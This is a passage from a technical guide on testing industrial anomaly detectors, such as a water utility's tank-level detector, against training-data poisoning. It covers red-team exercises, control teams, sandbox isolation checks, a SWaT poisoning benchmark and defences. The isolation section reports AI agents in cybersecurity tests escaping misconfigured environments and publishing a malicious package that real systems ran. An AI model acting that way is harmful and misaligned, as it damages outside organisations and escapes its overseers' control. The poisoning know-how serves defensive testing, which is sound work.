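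One participant praised the exercise but argued in *Thoughts* that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. A collaborative group can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, who may already have ways to share information but think the risks outweigh the benefits. The participant suggested asking which facts each party lacks. In the tank scenario, the sensor's manufacturer would need the serial number and software version, and a neighbouring utility would need to know which type of sensor to check. Neither would need to know the town's water consumption. A tabletop exercise built around such questions helps staff identify specific information they can agree to send.

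The participant also doubted that an AI incident differs much from any other and expected existing processes to adapt. This is partly right, since tampered sensors and stolen passwords are familiar problems. But an existing recovery plan may restore last night's backup, which in this scenario already contains the false readings. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether anyone in the room realises this. It doesn't help with the participant's other advice, to reduce the time to detect, contain and recover from an incident, because nobody has to detect the incident during a discussion.

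CISA has since issued its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners refers operators to the playbook for advice on working with others and voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents.

#### Simulations, copies and testbeds

Testers can answer the tank question most directly with an offline simulation. They can retrain the detector on dozens of poisoned datasets and find the poisoning budget at which the alarm comes too late. They can also repeat each run with a different starting week, so that one unusual week of demand does not determine the result.

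If the poison works, a parallel copy can show whether staff would have noticed. The copy receives today's readings through a one-way link, and testers add the poison only on the copy's side. The December 2025 guidance recommends one-way transfers with audited staging buffers, which are holding areas where the operator can inspect data in transit. Two detectors, one trained on clean data and the other on poisoned data, process the same day's readings. The largest budget takes 12 days because the copy runs in real time, which gives staff the same chances to notice as a real attack would. Staff who know they are watching a test copy will probably look harder than usual, though, so their detection time is likely to be shorter than in a real attack.

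Neither arrangement shows what happens when a controller acts on a false reading. Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues, in *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology* (2024), describe a testbed with industrial controllers from several manufacturers, built up over nine years. They note that testbeds are usually much smaller than the plants they represent. Their small size makes them better suited to testing single devices than a whole site, where many groups of devices interact.

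A testbed can be partly simulated. In one of the team's set-ups, the controller and operator panel are real, while the water tank, pump, valve and level sensor are simulated. The December 2025 guidance instead suggests using virtual controllers where testers don't need to model physical effects. A real controller with a simulated tank would probably be enough for the invented utility, because the water level depends on little more than inflow and outflow. A plant where one false reading moves many valves has more reason to pay for physical equipment.

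#### The no-notice exercise

CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments begin with a surprise attack and end with the attackers and defenders working together. In 2023, CISA ran one for about eight months at a large US federal agency. The red team imitated a foreign state, took control of the agency's Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation. It later used a wider range of tools, partly to attract attention. After five months the security team had not detected the attack, and the red team told them about it. Some system administrators had spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security team's knowledge.

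For the next three months, the red team and the defenders met regularly. The red team withheld the names of the files and machines it had used, so that the defenders would learn to recognise suspicious behaviour instead of searching for those names. CISA reports that response times for known techniques improved and that the defenders found methods they had previously missed.

This was a conventional red-team exercise on an office network and involved no model or training data, but some of the failures would matter more in a poisoning case. The agency kept certain logs for only 60 to 90 days, so if an attacker poisoned a model over four months, the earliest of those logs would be deleted before the attack ended. Its analysts also trusted file timestamps that the red team had altered. If a utility's staff did the same when dating the first poisoned record, they could choose a snapshot that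 already contains poisoned data. A data scientist who notices something strange about a retrained model may also be as cut off from the security team as those administrators were.

Surprise exercises take a lot of staff time and money. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), written for regulated tests of financial firms, describes four phases that take 60 to 63 weeks in total. Its weekly estimates add up to between about 410 and 950 hours for the head of the control team and between about 250 and 530 for each other member. The firm must also pay the outside testers. A small water utility could hardly spare the staff and money for such a test, and it doesn't need to. It can run an exercise on a narrower question in a few weeks, once an offline simulation has shown that the question matters.

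### Why poison stays out of the live plant

A false level from the tank's sensor reaches the pump controller as well as the detector, so a live test could itself flood the estate. Writing the false readings only to the historian avoids this, but the nightly job then trains on them, the backup system copies them, and an engineer may export them to build another model. Deleting the originals afterwards does not undo their effect on those models.

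The exercise would also weaken a detector that the town depends on, and a real fault or attack could occur in the meantime. Such a coincidence is plausible because, during the SILENTSHIELD assessment, CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same software flaw that the red team used to get in. Safety systems, which shut equipment down when readings pass a limit, should receive no test records, since they protect people if the rest of the exercise goes wrong.

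A red team can disturb a plant even if it writes no false readings. Staves and colleagues found that testing tools can slow a network with extra traffic, or send data that exhausts or crashes a controller. Most of the tools they tried did not severely reduce availability, but some consistently did. They propose examining a test with a method that process engineers use for control systems. The method combines a guideword, such as NO, MORE or REVERSE, with a property of the process to suggest what could go wrong. The team then works out causes, consequences and precautions.

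The same method works on the tank exercise. Combining REVERSE with "data flow" suggests that test records could move from the copy back into the historian. Combining MORE with "network traffic" suggests that copying 60 days of readings at once could delay messages to the pump controller. Combining OTHER THAN with "destination" suggests that a poisoned file could land in the live training folder. The researchers interviewed industry experts, who supported the approach. Their support is encouraging but doesn't prove that the approach prevents accidents.

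#### Harmless marked records

A no-notice test can use records that look suspicious but cannot affect a model's training. Suppose the invented utility's historian still holds a data series for a tank that closed years ago. No controller, report or model reads it. With the control team's approval, the red team uses a borrowed account at two in the morning to write a few hundred plausible water levels to that series. Each record carries a hidden exercise code. As a second barrier, the nightly training job rejects any record with the code. The control team has already tested this rejection successfully on an isolated copy.

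The security staff see the same warning signs as if someone had changed the live tank's records. The control team can time how long the staff take to notice the unauthorised entries, trace the account and list every model that could have been trained on them. Only the control team knows the code, because the staff could otherwise find the records by searching for it.

This test doesn't alter any model, so it cannot show whether staff would notice a poisoned one. The control team can test this in part by preparing a poisoned detector on an isolated copy and giving it to the defenders once they have found the records. The test also involves an intruder in the historian, whereas the attacker in the original scenario tampered with a sensor and never logged in. A utility that passes the test has therefore learned little about falsified sensors and still needs the simulation and the parallel copy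 to study them.

### Who knows, and who can stop it

Everyone can know about a tabletop exercise or an offline simulation. For a no-notice test, the ECB advises keeping the control team as small as possible and telling nobody outside it. The team works separately from the attackers and defenders. Its head needs the authority to run the test, direct access to senior management and a deputy who is always available. Including a senior executive lets the team make difficult decisions without telling anyone else about the test.

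These rules come from banking, where a mistaken shutdown is unlikely to cause physical damage such as flooding. A waterworks should add a process engineer who understands what each pump and valve does to the control team, and have a member of the team on call during every shift. If a supplier runs the detector, the team should also include a trusted person from that supplier, as the ECB advises for outside providers. Otherwise the supplier may notice the test and start a real investigation.

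Defenders who think an attack is real may take drastic action. The ECB's examples are shutting down critical servers, reporting an incident to the supervisor and calling the police. The head of the control team should then pause the test and reveal as little as possible, so that the test can resume later. At a waterworks, the defenders might isolate a pumping station or warn the public not to drink the water. The control team should stop either action at once, even if that reveals the exercise. To learn of such plans in time, it needs someone who can follow the incident calls without raising suspicion.

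Operators who don't know about an exercise can't ask for it to end. Any safety concern they report through normal channels must therefore reach the head of the control team, who should stop first and ask questions afterwards. The team should also write down in advance what ends the test automatically:

- a real fault, attack or severe storm
- a marked record found outside its assigned data series
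- a failed isolation check
- loss of contact with both the head of the control team and the deputy

The order to stop should go by telephone or another channel outside the company network. At the agency that CISA tested, staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team had compromised.

The red team needs to keep an exact log of its actions. When staff report something suspicious, the control team checks the log. If the red team didn't cause the event, the control team treats it as real and stops the exercise. CISA's team also left the logs of the agency it was testing intact so that defenders could reconstruct the attack. If the red team finds a dangerous weakness, it should report it immediately instead of waiting for the final presentation. CISA's team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server it had entered through, but the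 agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch.

### Checking that the isolation is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package in a public library. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

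Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first account, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed an incident from January, which staff found in August. The test environments had therefore been unsafe for months while everyone involved believed they were sealed.

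These tests involved AI agents instructed to break into computers. A poisoned tank detector will not try to leave its test environment, but other software could still copy it out. A scheduled job may copy the newest model into service every night, or a backup program may copy the test folder along with all the others. Either would be the failure Anthropic describes, in which people rely on isolation that nobody has checked. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which matters to any operator that uses AI agents as the red team.

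In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and monitor each run so that they can end it if the model leaves the agreed scope. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access, because a false claim may lead it to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

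Checking the configuration is necessary but may not be enough to contain a capable agent. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw that no check of the settings would have found. An operator that uses AI agents as attackers also needs the monitoring and the second environment. An operator that only runs a retraining program on a disconnected computer probably needs less.

Before each run of the tank simulation, someone who did not build the copy should work from inside it and try to reach the live historian, the live model store, company email and an outside website. Every attempt should fail, and the tester should record the results. The tester should then write one harmless marked record inside the copy and look for it the next morning in the live historian and the company's backups. This can reveal overnight jobs that move data out of the copy, which a daytime connection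 test would miss. The tester should repeat these checks after any software update or network change.

#### Marking and destroying the poison

Every poisoned file should carry the exercise code and a deletion date in its name. The control team keeps a register of each file's location and checksum. The live training system should reject any file or record with the code. Testers must keep the code out of the columns the model trains on, or the detector may learn to recognise the code instead of the false water level. People trying to find the poison should not see the register or the file names.

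When the exercise ends, the control team deletes the poisoned files, every model that testers trained on them, and any temporary or backup copies. It then searches live systems for the checksums in the register. A checksum matches only exact copies, so the team should also search for the code itself, in case someone has saved a file in another format. To repeat the test, the utility needs only the clean snapshot and the program that generated the poison, both kept under restricted access.

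The trained models need the most careful handling. A poisoned detector looks and runs like any other model file, so an engineer who finds one in a shared folder a year later, named something like "tank detector, latest", will have no reason to distrust it.

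## Running a poisoning simulation on a copy of the system

In an offline simulation, testers copy everything they need to build the model, train it on clean data and on corrupted versions of that data, and run the same test on each resulting model. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind, with 11 anomaly detectors and 396 training runs on corrupted data. They used public recordings from SWaT, the Singapore treatment plant in the Kravchik studies, so they didn't need access to a working plant.

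### The SWaT recordings

Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe how they made the recordings in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. The plant purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. Its historian stored the state of 51 sensors, pumps and valves once a second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days. Over the next four, the researchers launched 36 attacks, each lasting from a few minutes to an hour. They logged when each attack began and ended, so every second of data has a reliable label, normal or attack, which few operators have for their own plants.

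The data labelled "normal" can still include unusual readings. In one attack, a tank's level sensor gave a false reading for 12 minutes, and the data took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. If the "attack" label ends when the attack does, most of that disturbance is labelled normal. The recordings also begin with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill.

The SWaT recordings cover only eleven days, with no change of season and hardly any wear, so they can't be used to test how a detector performs when poisoning and ordinary drift happen together. They date from December 2015. iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, says on its web page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* that newer recordings are available, including about 100 hours of attack-free operation recorded in December 2023.

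### Freezing the copy

Testers first copy the training data, the data-preparation and training programs, all settings and the current model to an isolated computer, and record a checksum for every file. They later digitally sign each poisoned version of the data, partly to make it harder to confuse with the original. The NSA and its partners advise signing any revised dataset.

Operators can easily forget to copy the program that prepares the data. Ozbek and colleagues removed timestamps, invalid rows and seven columns whose values never changed, then scaled every remaining reading to a range of one. A copy that skips any of these steps trains a different detector from the one in service.

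A simple way to check the copy is to retrain it on the frozen clean data and compare the result with the live model. For the water utility's tank detector, both should raise nearly the same alarms on the past week's data. If they don't, the copy is missing something, perhaps a threshold that an engineer changed by hand.

### Setting aside trusted test data

Before poisoning any data, testers set aside two separate sets that they will leave unpoisoned, one for choosing the alarm threshold and one for the final test. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that choosing a threshold on the final test data gives the detector information it wouldn't have in service.

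The same paper criticises splitting records at random, because this mixes future behaviour into the training data. Ozbek and colleagues split at random for ten of their detectors, with 70% of the records for training and 15% for each of the other two sets. SWaT has one record a second, so a test record can be one second away from a training record and almost identical to it. The utility would do better to split by date, for example by training on 60 days, skipping a day so that lingering disturbances die out, and testing on the next two weeks.

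Test data from the historian may already be poisoned. Staff can compare it with records that an attacker with access to the historian could not have changed, such as handwritten inspection logs or readings from the pump's electricity meter.

Most utilities also have few or no recorded attacks, so they have to insert invented ones into genuine data. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) did this with SWaT, placing each attack at 20 different start times within half an hour of normal data and adjusting the inserted readings so that the plant moved plausibly from one state to the next. For the tank, testers could insert the false low reading at 20 different times of day, since a detector may spot it at night, when demand is steady, but miss it during the morning peak.

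### Measuring clean performance

Operators need a clean baseline to tell how much of a bad result comes from the poison. Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector on clean data three times, for a total of 33 baseline runs. They recorded the F1 score and false-negative rate, averaged over each detector's three runs.

The baseline can also show that a detector isn't worth poisoning. The team tried a twelfth detector, which tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal operation. Its clean F1 score was 0.201. Attacks make up 12.14% of the records, so flagging every record as an attack would score 0.217. The team dropped the detector because a further fall in its score would have meant nothing.

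### Corrupting the data and retraining

Ozbek and colleagues corrupted the training data in three ways. In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal record. In feature-noise injection, they changed the values in some existing normal records by small random amounts, typically about 15% of each sensor's usual spread.

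They used poisoning budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10%. If the clean training set has N records and the budget is p, testers add k = pN corrupted records, rounded down. The training set has then grown to N + k records, so the corrupted share of the final set is

k / (N + k) = pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p)

With 1,000 clean records and a budget of 10%, testers add 100 corrupted records, which make up 9.09% of the resulting 1,100. To make corrupted records 10% of the final set, they would have to add about 111. The gap is tiny for a budget of 1%, which gives a final share of 0.99%, but it grows with the budget, so studies that measure the share differently are not directly comparable.

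The formula applies only when testers add records. Feature noise changes existing records, so a 10% budget corrupts exactly 10% of the set. The same is true of the utility's tank detector. It always trains on the last 60 days of readings, so each false reading replaces a true one, and six days of false readings make up 10% of the training data.

#### Repeating with different seeds

Training involves chance. A random seed is a starting number that fixes a program's random choices, so anyone can repeat a run exactly. In the benchmark, the seed determined which records went into each set, which records the testers corrupted and how training began. Ozbek and colleagues repeated everything with three seeds.

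*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of image recognition, used one fixed random seed to test poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20%. Others can reproduce its results, but the study doesn't show whether poisoning different images would have done more damage.

Repeated runs also show which differences are small enough to be chance. The clean F1 scores of most detectors in the benchmark varied by less than 0.01 between seeds, so a loss of 0.4 is too large to explain that way. The F1 score of one histogram-based detector fell by at most 0.007 under contamination, which could easily be chance.

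Each detector needed 3 × (1 + 3 × 4) = 39 runs, because each of the three seeds required one clean run and one run for every combination of corruption type and budget. The eleven detectors produced 429 retained runs in total. The slower of the two neural networks took about 140 seconds to train on a data-centre graphics processor, so its 39 runs would take about an hour and a half. An operator with a single detector has time to run ten seeds instead of three. Simulating gradual poisoning takes longer, because every run must repeat the whole series of retrainings.

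### Logging the runs and destroying the poison

CISA and its partners recommend recording timestamps, inputs and outputs when monitoring a predictive maintenance system. A simulation needs the same records and a few more. For each run, testers should log the seed, the budget and the type of corruption, along with the times of these events:

- the first poisoned record enters the training copy
- each retraining starts and ends
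- each new model replaces the last one
- the detector raises an alarm
- the run ends, whether or not anyone has noticed the poison

Each event needs two times, one from the wall clock and one from the replayed data. If testers replay 60 days in three hours, an alarm after two hours means the attack would have run for 40 days. Testers need the first and last entries to calculate detection times later.

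Ordinary deletion isn't enough to destroy the poisoned files and models, because it normally leaves their contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. NSA and its partners advise securely erasing drives before reuse, for example by overwriting the data or destroying the key to an encrypted drive. Destroying the key is quick if the test computer's disk was encrypted from the start. The utility keeps the clean snapshot, the program that generated the poison, the seeds and the results.

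### What the benchmark found

The table gives each detector's clean results and its worst result across the 12 combinations of corruption type and budget. The last column is the clean F1 score minus the largest loss Ozbek and colleagues report.

| Detector | What it uses to judge a record | Clean F1 | Attack records missed when clean | Largest loss of F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its attempt to rebuild 30 seconds of readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.439 |
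| Local outlier factor | How close together nearby training records are | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | Its attempt to rebuild a single record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around normal records | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.746 |
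| PCA | The main patterns in which readings vary together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | How common each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to groups of similar records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation Forest | How easily random splits separate the record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.600 |

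The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads short sequences, scored highest without poisoning, at 0.881. Randomly injecting only 1% attack records, roughly an hour's worth among four to five days of normal ones, cut its score to about 0.440. PCA, a much simpler method, started lower but never lost more than 0.045.

Scores fell most for the three detectors that look at nearby training records. At their worst, they scored between 0.200 and 0.216, no better than a detector that flags every record. The nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, treats a record as normal if at least five training records are close to it. Once the training data contains a few records from an attack, similar records look normal too. PCA, by contrast, summarises all the records in a few broad patterns, which adding 1% more records barely changes.

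Isolation Forest did not degrade, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of the seconds under attack, though a detector that misses some seconds of an attack may still catch it. An operator that looked only at the loss column would choose Isolation Forest, even though it misses twice as much as the LSTM autoencoder when the training data is clean. The LSTM autoencoder has the best clean scores but could lose half its performance to an hour of bad data. Operators therefore need to report both clean accuracy and robustness, and suppliers should give both when they sell a detector.

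The false-negative rate can also mislead when reported without the F1 score. A detector that raises constant alarms misses no attacks, so contamination that makes it do this can appear to improve it.

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that PCA and the one-class SVM offered the best balance in their tests, but the LSTM autoencoder may suit some operators better. Its F1 score is 0.068 higher than PCA's on clean data and 0.329 lower when contamination has brought each to its worst score. Judged by F1 score alone, it would be the better choice on average unless the chance of such contamination were above about 17%. An operator with well-guarded training data might reasonably keep the LSTM autoencoder and focus on protecting the data.

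### How far to trust the example

The benchmark uses one dataset. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, poisoned four classifiers on three datasets of network traffic. Changing labels reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Methods that combine many decision trees held up better than a neural network and logistic regression, which is about as simple as PCA. Both studies found that robustness varies greatly between models, but together they don't show that simple models are generally safer.

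After each training run on contaminated data, Ozbek and colleagues also chose a new alarm threshold using genuine normal records and correctly labelled attacks. An operator unaware of the poisoning may set the threshold on data from the same corrupted historian and has few labelled attacks to correct it with, so its detector could do worse than those in the table.

No attacker in the benchmark adapted to the detector. The similarity-targeted method often did less damage than random picking at low budgets, so it didn't represent a worst-case attack. At a 10% budget, each method used nearly three-quarters of the available attack records, so the two added many of the same records. PCA's good result calls for particular caution because deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors by shifting what they learn as normal, as Rubinstein and colleagues showed in earlier work cited by Ozbek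 and colleagues. An operator that chooses PCA for its robustness should also test it against poison designed for PCA.

A simulation that splits its records into training and test sets at random may overstate some of the damage, because an injected attack record can come from the same attack as a test record, only seconds apart. This is realistic if the attacker rehearses the exact attack to come, but not if an unrelated attack was left in an archive by accident.

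The team split the LSTM autoencoder's data by time, unlike the other detectors' data, and used the second half of the attack days for its final test. But they injected a random sample of all the attacks into its training data, so some of those records were probably also in its test. Its fall to 0.440 is therefore not strictly comparable with the other detectors' declines. The two neural networks also had an advantage, because the team chose their settings partly for how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection.

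The size of the dataset is also puzzling. Ozbek and colleagues describe pooling the files from the normal days and the attack days, and report 449,919 records, of which 12.14% are attacks. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on plant controllers, gives the same figures for the attack days alone and a further 495,000 records for the normal days. A pool of both would contain about 945,000 records, with attacks making up less than 6%. If ten of the detectors learned only from the quiet periods between attacks, their "clean" data included hours when the plant was still recovering, and the baseline would have been slightly contaminated before the test began.

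### Keeping corrupted readings physically plausible

To go unnoticed in a plant, a false reading has to fit earlier readings and those from other sensors. Suppose the utility's tank has a floor area of 400 square metres and is gaining 200 cubic metres of water an hour. Its level rises by 50 centimetres an hour, or less than a centimetre a minute. A false reading 30 centimetres lower than the one a minute earlier would imply that the tank had lost 120 cubic metres while the pump was filling it, and a basic check on the rate of change would reject it. If all the poisoned test data is this implausible, the utility learns only that it can stop a careless attacker.

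Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found that replaying old normal readings during an attack raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the plant's readings. The alarms rose because the replayed values no longer matched the plant's other readings. The study tested attacks on a detector that had already been trained, but the same mismatch would expose poisoned data in a training set.

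The benchmark did not always meet this constraint. Its feature noise changed each sensor's readings independently, so a tank's recorded level could jump up and down with no water flowing. Small random changes also tend to cancel out over many records. The noise had little effect on any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the detectors can resist corruption that is biased, persistent or physically consistent. Simulating a level sensor that always reads slightly low would give the utility a fairer test.

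A physical simulation solves much of the problem by working out how the plant would respond. Testers give the simulated controller a falsely low reading of the tank level, and it keeps the pump running. The simulation then calculates the true level, flow and pressure for each following minute, so the other readings in the training copy agree with what the pump is doing. It also shows when the tank would overflow, which testers can compare with the time of the detector's alarm.

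#### Checking a simulated plant

A simulation helps only if it behaves like the plant. In *CoFacS*, Lenz, Schachtschneider and colleagues (2025) built a virtual factory that differed by at most 0.11% from a physical tabletop production line. This is an impressive match, but the parts of a model factory don't corrode or clog as those of a real one do.

The utility can make a similar comparison by running the simulation on a week of its own recorded pump commands and water demand, then checking the simulated tank level against the recorded one. If the two regularly differ by five centimetres, the simulation is too inaccurate for studying false readings that are off by two centimetres, although it may be accurate enough to predict an overflow.

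Physical models leave things out too. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a scale model of a water treatment plant with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and controllers, but the model uses air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of ultraviolet lamps. It can show a tank overflowing, but its data would be of little use for training a detector to monitor real ozone or ultraviolet disinfection.

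### Replaying attacks on PNNL's model plant

In summer 2025, PNNL used this model plant to test an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that a defender describes a known attack in plain English and the agent reconstructs it. The agent then launches the attack in an isolated environment, the defenders improve their protections, and the agent attacks again. One attack had more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

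The work concerned conventional cyberattacks, and nobody corrupted a model's training data. An operator therefore can't use the three hours to estimate how long a poisoning simulation would take or how soon staff would notice a poisoned model. The utility can still follow PNNL's practice of repeating the same attack after each improvement, because the saved seeds and generator let it recreate exactly the same poison. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a comparison on four machine-health datasets, found that training methods designed to tolerate contaminated data can improve detection. The utility could rerun its simulation with one of these methods and check whether the alarm now comes in time and whether the detector still performs as well on clean data.

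## Measuring detection

A simulation run's log contains several timestamps that could mark the start or end of detection, so two operators who choose different ones will report very different results from the same run.

### The timeline of a poisoning incident

Suppose the water utility tests its staff on a parallel copy of the tank detector. The copy retrains every night, and once a week an engineer compares the newest model with an older one. On 1 March, testers start feeding the copy false readings of the tank's level.

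| Event | What counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoned record accepted | A false record enters the data that the model learns from or retrieves | 1 March, 09:00 |
| First poisoned model in service | A model trained on that record replaces the previous one | 2 March, 03:00 |
| First alert | A check or a person flags something that the poison caused | 19 March, 14:00 |
| Confirmed detection | Staff confirm that the data or the model is corrupt | 21 March, 10:00 |
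| Containment | The poisoned model no longer influences operations, and no more poisoned data enters | 21 March, 16:00 |
| Verified recovery | A model that staff have verified as clean is back in service | 26 March, 10:00 |

The time to detect runs from the first event to the fourth, which is 20 days and one hour here. If the utility measured from the first alert instead, it would report 44 hours and leave out 91% of the delay. That figure can also improve when detection gets worse. Suppose a cruder comparison raised its first alert on 2 April and an engineer confirmed the corruption the next morning. The reported time would fall to less than a day, even though the false readings had gone unnoticed for almost two weeks longer.

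Conventional red-team exercises offer a model for the longer measure. CISA designed its SILENTSHIELD assessments to measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder can stay on a network before setting off an alarm.

The first alert still belongs in the log because it splits the delay into two parts with different remedies. In the example, the checks found nothing for 18 days, so they need to be better or more frequent. Staff then took almost two days to act on a warning, which calls for clearer procedures or more people.

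In a real attack, nobody sees the first poisoned record arrive, so investigators have to estimate its date afterwards. An exercise can test how well they do this. The defenders estimate the date the poisoning began, and the control team compares it with the log. An estimate that is five days late makes the time to detect look five days shorter.

Operators can use the offline simulation to set a deadline for detecting and containing the poisoning. The tank detector must raise its alarm within 20 minutes to prevent a flood. If the simulation shows that six days of continuous false readings delay the alarm beyond 20 minutes, the deadline is six days. Taking 20 days would then be a failure, however quickly staff acted on the alert.

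### Four places to detect poisoning

An operator can look for signs of poisoning at four points: the incoming data, the training process, the finished model's behaviour and the plant. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested several defences that work at or close to the first three points. They studied regression models, which predict a number such as tomorrow's water demand.

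Most earlier studies of such models assumed an attacker who only wants to do as much damage as possible. That tends to produce extreme records, which are easy to filter out. The simulated attacker in this study also tries to avoid notice, and chooses poisoned records by a score:

score = α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

The damage is the model's average squared error on clean data, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the risk of detection. At α = 0.1 the attacker cares almost only about avoiding detection, and the poisoned records lie about as far from a clean model's predictions as ordinary noise would put them.

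The researchers poisoned up to 45% of the training data in four public datasets, on loan rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They averaged every result over ten repetitions. Their attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attacks that beat the defences were not tailored to them. None of the data came from a plant. The researchers split the records at random to exclude drift, so the results don't show whether a defence can distinguish poisoning from drift.

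#### Checks on incoming data

The simplest checks test each record as it arrives. They flag a value if it is impossible, if it changed faster than it could have or if it is far from the usual range. These checks catch crude falsifications, as well as dead sensors and changes of unit.

Limit checks miss false records that stay within the limits, which are the kind a stealthy attacker uses. Each of those records does less damage, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker can make up for this by adding more of them. Plants often buy identical devices from a few suppliers, so one security flaw may give an attacker access to many sensors with little extra effort. This is plausible for hundreds of flow meters across a city, but less so for a tank with a single level sensor, where the attacker must wait for each new reading to add another false record.

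The number of false alarms depends on the number of records. A sensor that reports once a minute produces 1,440 readings a day. If a check wrongly flags one reading in 1,000, staff get about 1.4 false alarms a day from that sensor, and about 73 a day from a plant with 51 signals, the number the SWaT historian recorded. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 12 hours a day to investigate, so staff would soon loosen the limits or stop investigating. Rejecting flagged records automatically takes no staff time, but it also removes genuine extremes, such as demand on the hottest day of the year, and those are the most important records for a forecasting model.

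#### Checks during training

Three other defences check how well each record fits the model during training, on the assumption that poisoned records stand out. TRIM trains a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, trains again on those and repeats. Huber regression keeps every record but gives less weight to those with large errors. SEVER looks for records that have an unusually large influence on the model's parameters.

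Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured each defence by how much it reduced the model's error compared with using no defence. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most defences made the linear models less accurate than no defence. Once more than roughly 15% of the data was poisoned, some also failed against an attacker who ignored detection. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset. Most defences also fell short when the team tested neural networks on two of the datasets.

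Using a defence can be worse than having none, because it may remove the wrong records. In one artificial example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. A large amount of poison also makes the model fit the poisoned records more closely, until the genuine records have the larger errors and look like the outliers. In another artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they reached about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

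An operator doesn't know that number. The team set the defences to reject 40% of the records because it was testing poisoned shares of up to 45%. The utility's tank detector trains on 60 days of readings, so this setting would discard 34,560 of its 86,400 records. If 10% of the records were false and the defence found every one, it would still discard 25,920 genuine records, or 18 days of good data. False alarms at this stage therefore reduce accuracy instead of taking up staff time, and nobody may notice. A lower setting would discard less good data but let more poison through, and the 40% setting probably explains part of the defences' poor results.

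The team's own defence, BayesClean, calculates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects records that fall outside a band around them. It doesn't need an estimate of the poisoned share. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20 to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well at lower shares. However, the band extended only about half a standard deviation from the prediction, which would exclude many genuine records from a clean dataset. BayesClean also made some of the neural networks worse. Operators trying this or a similar defence should first run it on clean data and include an undefended model at every poisoning budget.

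#### Comparison with trusted data or an older model

A small set of trusted records gives a defence data that the attacker has not influenced. DUTI, another method in the study, looks for the training records that contribute most to a model's errors on such a set. It performed well on most datasets but poorly on house prices, where the trusted set held only eight records, compared with 48 to 296 for the other datasets. Eight may be too few, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test this explanation.

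Trusted data reveals errors only in the situations it covers. The attacker in the study tried to raise the model's average error, which is the easiest kind of damage to find with a general test set. An attacker who wants the tank detector to accept one false reading may leave its average performance unchanged, so the utility's test set has to include that case.

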